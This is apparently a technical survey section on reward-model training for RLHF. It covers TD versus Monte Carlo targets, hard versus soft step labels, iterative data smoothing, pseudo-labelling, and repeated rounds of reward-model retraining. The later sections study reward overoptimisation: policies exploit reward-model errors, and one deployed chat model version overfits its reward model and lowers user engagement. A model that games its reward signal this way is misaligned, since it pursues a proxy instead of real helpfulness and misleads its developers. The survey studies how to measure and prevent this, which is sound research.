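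A practical benefit of TCRM is that one frozen model can serve as both the reward model and the value function that PPO, a common algorithm for training policies, normally needs. This reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, while the policy's scores from a separate reward model remained comparable. Nikulkov also had another language model judge the policies' answers, but in a test of a version with a small trainable add-on, which saved memory but no time. The judge preferred answers from the policy trained with this version in 33.7% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 34.3%.

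### Temporal-difference targets for robots

Wu and colleagues compared TD and Monte Carlo targets for training a reward model. The model, a vision-language network with four billion parameters, uses images of a robot to predict the probability that the robot will complete its task. They trained it with squared error on 1,600 attempts at the tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark.

| Measure | TD | Monte Carlo |
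|---|---|---|
| Scores rise during expert demonstrations (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Scores fall when demonstrations run backwards (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Successful attempts rank above failed ones (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Squared error of the last score (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.04 |

TD targets do much better on the two measures of change over time, and Monte Carlo targets do slightly better on squared error. But an accurate probability of success doesn't have to rise steadily. On an easy task it could be close to 1 from the first frame, and a model that predicted this would do badly on the first measure. Squared error is measured only at the last moment of each attempt, where both versions train on the outcome itself. None of the four measures tests whether attempts scored 0.6 halfway through succeed 60% of the time, and the two kinds of target should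 differ most on this.

The example plots still suggest a problem with Monte Carlo targets. The network trained on them gave high scores throughout a successful attempt, but also relatively high scores during a failed attempt in which the robot never grasped the object. With only about 40 attempts per task, the network may have memorised how individual attempts ended based on their opening frames. TD targets make this harder because they differ from one moment to the next. Robot policies trained with the TD version's scores improved by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points, but Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of target only on score quality, not on policy performance.

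### Hard and soft labels for reasoning steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. *TDRM* (2025) trains one with temporal differences, but developers more often create a label for each step by sampling. They stop a solution after the step, let a language model finish it several times, and count how often the model reaches the correct answer. This also gives a Monte Carlo estimate, but from several endings instead of one.

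With eight continuations and a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated rate is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/8}$, or about 0.18. In 29% of cases, the estimated rate is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 continuations per step. Measures of progress are noisier. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a reward equal to the success rate plus its change since the previous step, measured with a reference policy. If both rates are 0.5 and each is estimated from eight continuations, the change has a standard error of 0.25.

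A *soft* step label is the success rate. *SCAN* (2025) defines the *hard* label as 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Extra sampling affects the two labels differently.

| True success rate | Standard error of soft label, 8 samples | Hard label is 1, 8 samples | Hard label is 1, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 15% | 48% |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 57% | 97% |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

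Soft labels are right on average, so their errors cancel over many similar steps, and more samples make each label more accurate. With hard labels, more samples change what the label means. If a step contains a mistake that the language model recovers from 2% of the time, the chance that its hard label is 1 rises from 15% with eight samples to 48% with 32.

The choice between soft and hard labels also depends on what the score should measure. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the correctness of the steps so far from the *value* of a partial solution, which is its chance of leading to the right answer, and cites evidence that the two could be unrelated. A partial solution can have a low value after a correct first step if the problem is very hard, and a high value despite an arithmetic slip if the model usually corrects it. Soft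 labels estimate value, while hard labels are a rough attempt to measure correctness.

The clearest comparison of hard and soft labels is in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which compares models trained on each, using eight continuations per step. With 3 million training examples, the results did not differ significantly. The researchers then kept only the solutions for which the sampled labels and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. On the remaining 1.5 million, hard labels did substantially better. The paper argues that noise had hidden this difference, and that soft labels below 1 on correct steps make it harder to tell good steps from bad.

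The filter probably also favoured hard labels. It removes wrong steps that were labelled 1 because a lucky continuation recovered from them, which is the main error in hard labels of 1, but correct steps on hard problems keep their low soft labels. One of the two tests was ProcessBench, which measures correctness. The result supports using hard labels on filtered data to find mistakes. It is weaker evidence about predicting success from a partial solution, where soft labels are correct on average. Later work uses both kinds of label. *SCAN* uses hard labels, while the Monte Carlo baseline in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* uses the success rate.

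Both kinds of label depend on the language model that writes the continuations. A weak model may fail after a correct step, which makes the label too low, while a model that checks its own work may repair a wrong step, which makes the label too high. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects for these repairs and then refines the labels over several rounds, instead of leaving them tied to a single policy. Resampling with a stronger language model can raise an unchanged step from zero successful continuations out of eight to five, which changes its hard label from 0 to 1.

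## Replacing hard labels with the model's own predictions between epochs

After each *epoch*, or pass over the training data, a reward model's predictions can partly replace the hard preference labels. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) proposed this in *Iterative Data Smoothing* because reward models often get worse on new comparisons when they train on the same data more than once.

### A thousand comparisons against one

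Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response beats each of the others with probability 0.73. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once.

The first response should win about 731 of the 1,000 comparisons, so the pairwise logistic loss is lowest at the correct margin, log(731/269), or 1.00. The third response appears in only one comparison, so with a hard label the best margin is plus infinity if the label favours the first response and minus infinity if it favours the third. The label favours the third response 27% of the time, and a policy that maximises the learned reward then picks that response and earns 0 instead of 1.

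The infinite margin takes many steps to develop. When all scores are equal, every label has a gradient of the same size, so one step of gradient descent changes each score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Even if the single record is wrong, the first step raises the first response's score by 461 units, lowers the second's by 462 and raises the third's by 1. With more training, the gradient from the 1,000 comparisons shrinks as the prediction approaches 0.73, while the single record keeps raising the third response's score. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain why stopping after one or two epochs works well in practice.

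Early stopping also distorts the scores. The second and third responses are equally good, but after one step they are 463 units apart. A response that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons gets 200 units, but one that wins all ten of its comparisons gets only 10.

In most language-model datasets, nearly every pair appears only once, so the example applies to them only loosely. The equivalent of a common pair is a pattern that many pairs share, such as a polite refusal being preferred to a dangerous answer. A network can learn such a pattern in the first epoch and memorise individual records later.

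### Updating the model, then the labels

Iterative data smoothing (IDS) alternates between two updates. The first trains the reward model on the current labels with the pairwise logistic loss. The second moves each label $y_i$ towards the model's new prediction,

$$y_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y_i + \beta\,\sigma(m_i),$$

where $m_i$ is the pair's margin and $\beta$ is the label rate. Unlike RE-PO, which returns to the recorded label every time it computes a soft label, IDS overwrites the label. After $t$ epochs, the original label has a weight of only $(1-\beta)^t$.

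Suppose each epoch changes a pair's margin $d$ by $a\,(y-\sigma(d))$, where $a$ is larger for pairs that appear more often. Take a rare pair with $a = 0.05$ and a label of 1, and a common pair with $a = 5$ and an average label of 0.75. In the first epoch, the rare pair's margin rises from 0 to 0.05 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.025, so the model predicts 0.506. With a label rate of 0.7, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.506 = 0.65.

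| | Rare pair: margin | Rare pair: label | Common pair: margin | Common pair: prediction | Common pair: average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Epoch 1 | 0.025 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Epoch 2 | 0.032 | 0.55 | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Epoch 3 | 0.035 | 0.52 | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The rare pair's margin stops near 0.036. With a fixed label of 1, the margin would reach about 1.5 after 100 epochs and 3.9 after 1,000. The model's prediction for the common pair ends close to the observed frequency of 0.75. The model therefore learns almost nothing from the rare pair's label, which limits the damage if the label is wrong but loses useful information if it is right.

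### Where the labels come to rest

Zhu and colleagues prove that IDS has only one stationary point, a state that further training leaves unchanged. There, every margin is zero and every label is one half, so the developer would have to stop training before the method erased what the model had learned.

The proof uses a simplified equation in which all records of a pair share one label, even the records that favour the other response. Under that equation, the common pair's prediction falls from 0.78 to 0.67 and then 0.60 in the first three epochs, and continues towards 0.50. The algorithm itself, however, gives each record its own label, so any margin is stationary if the average label equals the prediction. This is why the common pair in the table stays at 0.77.

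In the algorithm as written, the labels may lock in whatever prediction the model has reached when they are updated. The pair that settles at 0.77 with $a = 5$ settles at 0.64 with $a = 2$ and at 0.88 with $a = 10$. A real epoch consists of many small steps, which may bring the prediction to 0.75 before the labels change, and the label update then preserves that value. If the model has learned too little or too much by then, later epochs can correct only part of the error, because the labels have already moved towards the model's predictions.

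A second theorem guarantees that the prediction for a common pair stays close to its observed frequency, but only if the label rate times the training time is small. One of the two terms in its error bound is $2(1-e^{-\beta T})$, where $\beta$ is the label rate and $T$ is the training time. If each epoch counts as one unit of time, a label rate of 0.001 makes this term 0.02 after ten epochs. Zhu and colleagues used a label rate of 0.7 in their neural network experiments. At that rate, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error, after a single epoch, and only 9% of the original label remains after two. The theorem therefore can't explain the neural network results.

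Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps the hard labels and multiplies each record's loss by a confidence weight. The true margins are among the stationary points of this weighted loss, but the variant overfitted and performed worse than IDS.

### Experiments with smoothed labels in 2024

In the first test, Zhu and colleagues used 60 comparisons to fit a separate score for each of 10 or 20 options, with a label rate of 0.001. Ordinary training overfitted, and so did a method that subtracts more from the scores of rarely compared options. With IDS, the test loss fell and then levelled off. They used only one random seed.

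The network experiments used reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's HH data. The human labels were replaced with random draws from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was treated as the truth. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss with iterative data smoothing (IDS) fell and then levelled off.

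At the end of each epoch, they restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, because unsuitable labels in one epoch could harm the model. This step also keeps the loss curve from rising far, so it may account for some of the difference from ordinary training.

The policy results are a better test of IDS against early stopping, because Zhu and colleagues used the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss for both methods. They trained a 125-million-parameter policy with each reward model. The true reward started to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept growing with IDS. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, ordinary training lost little test accuracy, but the resulting policies still differed significantly.

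These models are small by current standards. The only noise in the labels was Bradley-Terry randomness, so the experiments don't test what happens when annotators share a mistaken preference. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such bias could also contribute to overfitting and overoptimisation.

### Labelling new pairs

More recent work mostly uses the model's predictions to label additional data. In *self-training*, a reward model learns from human labels, then predicts which response is better in unlabelled pairs and trains on those predictions, called *pseudo-labels*. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. They kept a pseudo-label only if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.8, added it to the human-labelled data as a hard label, and repeated the process three times.

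Using a hard label matters because a soft label equal to the model's prediction would give no gradient. Hard pseudo-labels make the model more confident in its current prediction for every selected pair. This can improve its predictions on other pairs because it scores all pairs with the same weights.

| Model | Share of data with human labels | RewardBench before self-training | After three rounds | Trained on all human labels |
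|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | One quarter | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B | One sixteenth | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM (0.4B) | None | 58.0% | 70.1% | Not tested |

PairRM was already a reward model, so He and colleagues trained it on its own labels alone. Its average rose by 12 points, but its accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard category fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is below chance. Gemma-2B also did worse on Chat Hard than before any preference training. They attribute Gemma-2B's result to opposite length biases, since Chat favours longer responses and Chat Hard favours shorter ones. PairRM gained only 1.3 points on Chat, so a trade-off between the two categories doesn't fully explain its drop on Chat Hard. Self-training may have strengthened a preference that PairRM already had.

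Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) applied self-training on a larger scale in *GRAM-R²*. Their generative reward model writes a comparison of the two responses before choosing one. They trained it on a million labelled pairs, then ran three rounds of self-training, each with 500,000 new unlabelled pairs. They filtered the pseudo-labels by taking a majority vote over several runs and discarding labels with low confidence. The eight-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a generative model trained on the same labelled preferences. The gain reflects the pseudo-labels, the added written reasons and a final round of training on human labels.

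A generative model can also combine its current verdicts with its earlier pseudo-labels. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model judge each pair eight times and codes each verdict as −1 or +1. It adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. For example, if the new verdicts average −0.25 and the earlier labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.25 and the new label is +1.

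With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ConsistRM averaged 73.5 over five benchmarks, while reinforcement learning on human labels averaged 72.5. Without the earlier labels, ConsistRM's average fell to 70.4, slightly below the 70.9 of the model before training. ConsistRM also rewards written comparisons that resemble each other, and without this reward it averaged 72.2.

Liang, Liu and colleagues describe ConsistRM as training without human annotations, but they used human labels to choose the training pairs. They removed every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label. A developer without such labels could not apply this filter.

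### Pseudo-labels for single responses

Labelling single responses is also difficult because their scores may not be comparable across prompts. The pairwise loss depends only on the margin between two responses to the same prompt, so a model may score the preferred and rejected responses 101 and 100 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 would label both responses to the first prompt good and both responses to the second bad. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *PerSPL*, a method that learns a separate reward for each user from a few comparisons and a large pool of unlabelled responses.

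PerSPL penalises the squared average of each pair's two scores, which pulls them towards opposite values, such as 0.5 and −0.5. Across four settings, adding pseudo-labels without this penalty lowered accuracy for users in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 points, while adding them with the penalty raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The penalty had almost no effect when the model trained only on human labels, so a developer who tested it in that setting alone could conclude that it was unnecessary.

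Xu, Wei and colleagues also tested PerSPL with flipped labels. Its lead over the strongest competing method grew to 5.1 points with 40% of the labels flipped and 6.7 points with 50% flipped. But at 50% the labels contain no information about preferences, so the lead there must come from something else, such as chance or differences between the models.

A cleaner experiment fixed the flip rate at 20% and compared PerSPL with the same model trained without pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7% when the unlabelled responses came from the same language models as the labelled ones, but by only 0.7 points when all the unlabelled responses came from other language models.

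### How a shared error becomes unanimous

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between an accurate summary and a longer one with a wrong date. If annotators click the wrong button 15% of the time, about 850 labels favour the accurate summary. A reward model that learns this pattern assigns a probability of 0.85 to the accurate summary being preferred in similar pairs. If the threshold for assigning a pseudo-label is 0.8, all its pseudo-labels for such pairs are correct, making them more reliable than the human labels.

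Now suppose the annotators skim, and 850 of the 1,000 labels favour the longer summary. The model is just as confident, but all its pseudo-labels are wrong. Adding 9,000 of them cuts the share of correct labels from 15% to 1.5% and raises the best-fitting margin in favour of the longer summary from 1.73 to 4.18. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the model's confidence can't be used to tell them apart. Soft labels, as in IDS, would leave the prediction at 0.85, which would preserve the error without strengthening it.

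A shared error can also be too small to notice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers annotators whose temporary condition shifts a preference from 0.50 to 0.53. This changes the margin by 0.12, but if the shift affects a whole class of prompts, the reward model learns it as a consistent advantage for one kind of response. More labels from annotators in the same condition would make the estimate of 0.53 more precise without correcting the shift.

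Trained models already make systematic errors of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs that isolate superficial features of a response. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The features' average correlation was +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. If these models labelled new data, they would add many more examples of the same mistakes.

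Experiments on policies show how such errors can build up. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a language model that learned from majority votes over its own answers. Its performance improved at first and then quickly collapsed, and the accuracy of its pseudo-labels kept falling before the collapse. Masking the wrong labels stabilised training, which suggests that they were the main cause. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also find, in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, that self-rewarding models over-reward mistakes they are confident about. A reward model trained on a fixed set of responses doesn't change the answers it judges, so its errors may build up more slowly.

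### Keeping the original labels and using a second labeller

The simplest protection is to keep the original human labels in the loss with a fixed weight. PerSPL gives them 60% to 80% of the combined weight, depending on the dataset. In the example with skimming annotators, a weight of 70% would limit the share for the longer summary to 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 1 = 89.5%, and the margin to 2.14 instead of 4.18. This slows the error's growth but doesn't remove the error, because the human labels contain it too. Keeping the human labels in the dataset without fixing their weight gives weaker protection, because their share shrinks as pseudo-labels are added. In He et al.'s experiments, pseudo-labels made up 56.5% of Gemma-2B's training data by the third round.

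PerSPL also starts each round with a newly initialised reward model and replaces all the pseudo-labels, so old mistakes can't persist in the weights, though they can still pass to the next model through the new pseudo-labels. PerSPL uses only the human-labelled comparisons to convert scores into probabilities, but the model has trained on those, so the probabilities may be too confident. Comparisons withheld from training would be safer for this step.

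A stricter confidence threshold removes uncertain labels but keeps confident mistakes. *LEASE* (2024), which studies reward models for reinforcement learning from recorded behaviour, warns that it also makes the data less varied. The selected pairs are those the model already predicts with high confidence, so the close comparisons, where labels would help most, remain unlabelled.

A clean validation set can reveal a shared error if its labels come from people who don't make that error. If the same skimming annotators label the validation pairs, 85% of those labels will favour the longer summary, and a model that has learned the mistake will score higher for it. The set also needs enough pairs of each kind to measure accuracy on each kind separately. PairRM's average accuracy rose in every round, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the decline on Chat Hard.

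The labels can also come from a different model. *DeDPO* (2026), a method for training image generators on preferences, compares labels from the model being trained with labels from a separate pretrained model that can read images. The separate model's labels stay fixed once training starts, so its mistakes remain in the data but can't grow along with those of the model being trained.

The fixed labeller can be an earlier copy of the same model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), labels from a fixed checkpoint made policy training much more stable than labels from the changing policy. Performance was comparable, so refreshing the labels brought little benefit. But a fixed copy keeps all its original errors, and only a labeller with different errors can correct them, so Tan and colleagues combine the rewards of several diverse models.

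A second model helps only if it judges which response is better. GRAM-R² uses a separate model to write reasons for each pseudo-label, but gives that model the label to justify. If the label favours a summary with the wrong date, the second model argues for that summary. Later filters remove malformed, irrelevant or overlong reasons, but a well-written argument for the wrong summary can still enter the training data.

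## Retraining on new comparisons as the policy changes

New comparisons add outside information, whereas pseudo-labels only reuse what a model already predicts. Developers usually collect these comparisons on the latest policy's responses. In each round of this process, called *iterated RLHF*, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, and people or an AI judge pick the better one. The developer retrains the reward model on the new pairs, with or without the old ones, then trains the policy against the new reward model, usually with a penalty on the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy. The updated policy generates the responses for the next round.

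The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains why one round is often not enough. The first reward model learns from the initial policy's outputs, few of which deserve a high score, so it is unreliable at the high rewards the policy is trained to reach. The survey also notes that repeating the process is slow and expensive.

### How far one reward model can take a policy

The standard measurement of overoptimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices, and optimised policies against these. The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the initial and the optimised policy, the gold reward under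 reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, chosen for illustration, the gold reward peaks at 5.0 when $d$ is about 20, drops to 3.1 at 40 and is negative at 60. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to the win rates of DPO and related methods, so overoptimisation doesn't require a separate reward model.

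Suppose the developer covers the distance of 20 in four rounds of 5, each with a new reward model that follows the same curve. Each round adds 5 × (1 − 0.25 log 5) = 2.99 to the gold reward, for a total of 12.0, compared with 5.0 for a single round. In general, $k$ rounds yield $\beta d\log k$ more gold reward than one round over the same total distance $d$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive this by assuming that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The gain can't keep growing with $k$, because the curve probably doesn't hold near the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

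The new comparisons matter more than the extra training. In the same experiments, training for four epochs on one dataset gave no higher gold reward than training for one, but training for one epoch on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

### Closer responses and weaker labels

The constants may change because later comparisons can be harder. Suppose the better response in a typical first-round pair has a true margin of 2, so careful annotators prefer it with probability 0.88. By the third round, the policy's responses are more alike, and the margin has fallen to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. With $n$ labels and a preference probability of $p$, the estimated margin has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. Getting an estimate two standard errors above zero takes about 10 labels at a margin of 2 and 68 at a margin of 0.5. The number of votes needed for a majority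 to be right 95% of the time grows even faster, from 3 to about 45.

The simple agreement formula also overestimates the flip rate more when the two responses are closer in reward. Even if annotators make no errors, the formula gives a flip rate of 12% at a reward margin of 2 and 38% at a margin of 0.5.

Real flip rates can change as well. Suppose an audit in round one finds a 10% flip rate, but annotators mislabel 25% of the closer pairs in round three. The better response is then recorded as preferred with probability 0.56. A channel correction that still assumes 10% fits a probability of 0.58 and a margin of 0.31, while the true margin is 0.5. If the annotators had instead improved from 20% to 5%, a correction that still assumed 20% would fit a margin of 0.77.

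A fixed amount of label smoothing also suits some rounds better than others. With soft labels of 0.9 and 0.1, the margin that minimizes the loss for a pair with one label is log 9, or 2.20. This is close to the true margin in round one but more than four times the true margin in round three. A developer who audits a sample in each round and stores the round number with every record can give each round its own correction.

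### What a new reward model does to old scores

A pairwise label keeps its meaning when the reward model changes. If annotators preferred response X to response Y in round one, that preference still holds in round three, provided the annotation instructions haven't changed. Scores stored from an earlier reward model aren't directly comparable with a later model's scores, because the pairwise loss doesn't fix the zero point and the learned scale can also change.

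| Response | Score from the round-one model | Score from the round-two model |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 11 |
| Y | 1 | 7 |
| Z, written in round two | Not scored | 8 |

Both models score X above Y, but the second model's scores equal twice the first's plus 5. The second model gives Z a score of 8, which looks much better than X's stored score of 3 from the first model, but the second model would give X an 11. A reward model trained by rating regression on a mixture of stored and new scores would learn this error.

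The developer can *re-anchor* the old scores by scoring a shared set of responses with both models and fitting a line from the old scores to the new ones. Here the line has a slope of 2 and an intercept of 5, so an old score of 1.5 corresponds to a new score of 8. A line can fit any two points exactly, so testing the fit requires many more responses. If the points scatter widely around the line, the models rate the responses' relative quality differently, and changing the zero or scale won't reconcile their scores.

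*Centring* subtracts an average so that every model has the same zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton shift each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's responses average zero. The reference responses have to stay the same across rounds, because centring on the current policy's responses would make the average zero every time and hide any progress. Dividing by the current spread causes a similar problem, because a difference of 0.5 between nearly equal responses can then look as large as a difference of 2 did in round one. The pairwise loss also allows shifts that vary between prompts, which a single average can't correct, so comparing scores across prompts requires reference responses for each prompt. The sum-to-zero regulariser described earlier limits drift during training, but it doesn't align the scales of two separately trained models.

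The third remedy is to regress only on differences between scores. Adding a constant to both scores does not change the old difference between X and Y, which is 2. But the new difference is 4, so the developer still has to match the scales.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

The most systematic study of repeated rounds is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025). They used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The policy had 410 million parameters and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model for five epochs and optimised the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran nearly all configurations with eight random seeds and evaluated on 2,000 unseen prompts.

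The study compared three choices that a developer faces in every round.

| Choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All rounds, the latest round, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds did best; the sample was slightly ahead of the latest round |
| Reward | Latest model, mean or minimum of all models' scores, or average of their weights | With 70 million parameters, combining models brought no significant gain over the latest one |
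| Starting policy | Original policy, latest policy, or a blend of weights | The original policy was the most reliable |

In the first round, the judge's score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. When every round restarted from the original policy, the final scores stayed positive even at high divergence, whichever data the reward model was trained on. Training on all the data helped most at divergences of 50 to 200. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

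Taking the mean or the minimum of all the reward models' scores worked considerably better with 160 million parameters and came close to training one model on all the data. Both methods require running every earlier reward model during policy training. Training on all the data also adds computation. Over four rounds, the reward models train on 10,000 comparisons per epoch in total, compared with 4,000 if each uses only its own round's data.

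Starting each round from the latest policy worked badly because a policy that had overoptimised seldom recovered. The average score with this method did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover. Restarting from the original policy avoids this problem but discards whatever the policy has learned.

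The advantage of using all the data may come more from quantity than variety. By round four, the reward model trained on all the data had 4,000 comparisons, while the others had 1,000. Training on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all rounds did only slightly better than training on the latest 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that, in their setup, reward models of every size stayed near chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Wolf and colleagues don't report a control with 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, so their results don't separate the benefit of fresh comparisons from the benefit of more comparisons.

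The simulated judge leaves out much of what makes later rounds difficult. It applies the same standard throughout, and the study describes no added label noise, so its answers stay consistent even when two responses are almost equal, where human labels would become less reliable. The judge is also a learned reward model with its own errors, and a smaller model that moves closer to it may be copying them. Wolf and colleagues rescaled both models' scores to mean zero and variance one to compare their distributions. The distributions still grew apart at high KL divergence in every round, a difference only partly visible in the average scores.

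### Changing the loss between rounds

Wolf and colleagues used the pairwise logistic loss in every round, so their study can't show whether another loss would work better in later rounds. No published experiment seems to compare, for example, smoothed and unsmoothed labels over several rounds.

The nearest is by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, who change the weight of each old comparison and collect no new ones. If $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote responses A and B and $\pi_i$ is the current policy, the pair's loss is multiplied by

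$$w = \frac{\pi_i(A)\,\pi_i(B)}{\pi_1(A)\,\pi_1(B)}.$$

A pair whose responses have both become twice as likely gets a weight of 4. The weighted average then estimates the loss on pairs that the current policy would write. Weighting helps when the reward model is too small to fit every response well, because it directs the model's capacity to the responses that the current policy is likely to write. Weighting can't supply information about a kind of response that no annotator has seen.

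On summarisation, three stages of this method raised a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds and judged by a larger reward model. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy improved from 64.9% to 79.8%. But the method also changes the KL penalty, which in each stage keeps the policy near the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. A single-seed test separated the effects of these changes.

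| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| New KL penalty, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new penalty accounts for most of the gain. The weights in the language-model experiments were nearly equal because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 to reduce their variance, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. Ratios for whole responses can be much more extreme than that, so the weighting may still matter, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the headline results. Resetting the value function and optimiser alone made little difference, but that test kept the original reward model. The full method resets both whenever it switches to a new reward model, because the old value function predicts the previous model's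 scores.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts a reward model to the current policy's responses throughout PPO, and reports faster training and better results on an evaluation dataset.

Another change to the loss encourages exploration. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that pools the comparisons from all rounds and subtracts $\alpha J^{\star}(r)$ from the usual loss, where $J^{\star}(r)$ is the value that the best policy could achieve under the candidate reward $r$. Among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, training then favours one that gives some responses high scores. The next policy tries those responses, and new labels show whether they deserve the scores. The method measures $J^{\star}$ relative to a calibration policy, because adding a constant to every score would otherwise raise $J^{\star}$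 without changing the pairwise loss. The theoretical guarantees cover linear models.

### When retraining doesn't correct the error

Fresh comparisons should expose a reward model's mistakes, since a policy that exploits a mistake produces many examples of it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeated retraining can still fail because the policy also determines what data the reward model learns from. A policy trained to account for the next reward model would avoid responses whose scores will fall after retraining. Ordinary training ignores the policy's effect on the next reward model and maximises the current score.

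For a reward model trained with squared error, they approximate the missing term for a response with score $r$ and true quality $U$ by

$$-(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2,$$

where $\nabla r$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's weights. The term penalises overrated responses, most of all those whose scores respond strongly to training. The pairwise version replaces $r-U$ with the predicted minus the true preference probability.

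Since $U$ is unknown in practice, they estimate the term from two successive reward models. If retraining lowers a response's score from 3.0 to 2.2, the earlier score was probably too high, and they add a penalty proportional to the 0.8 drop to the policy's objective. The changes of zero and scale described above can distort this comparison. The pairwise version uses changes in margins, so a shift in zero cancels, but a change of scale does not.

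In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary training approached the best response and then drifted away. The corrected version, which used the true quality, reached it. Each round added five samples, and the reward model trained on only the latest 50, so each sample left the training set after ten rounds. Collapse was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true quality, and a larger network substantially improved ordinary training.

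The language-model test used a one-billion-parameter Llama policy, a frozen Llama model of the same size as the judge, and a reward model in which only the last layer was trained. Another language model compared the policies on 817 questions. It preferred the policy trained with the judge's true preferences in the correction on 440 questions and the ordinary policy on 256. The version that a developer could use in practice won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. The evidence for this version is weak, since its one-sided p-value of 0.029 would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test.

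Overoptimisation between rounds has occurred in a production system with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's models for social chat. The team kept refreshing the preference data and trained Bradley-Terry reward models with 70 billion parameters. Of the eight versions deployed after launch, only version 12 failed to increase user engagement. In a seven-day trial, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. On user conversations, the reward model had preferred version 12's responses to the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%.

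Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations from which the reward model's training data was drawn. They now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60%, with a ceiling of 65%. This limits how far the policy moves before new comparisons arrive, as would splitting a distance of 20 into four rounds of 5. The evidence for the exact ceiling is one clear failure, and they measured engagement, which can rise without the answers becoming more accurate or helpful.

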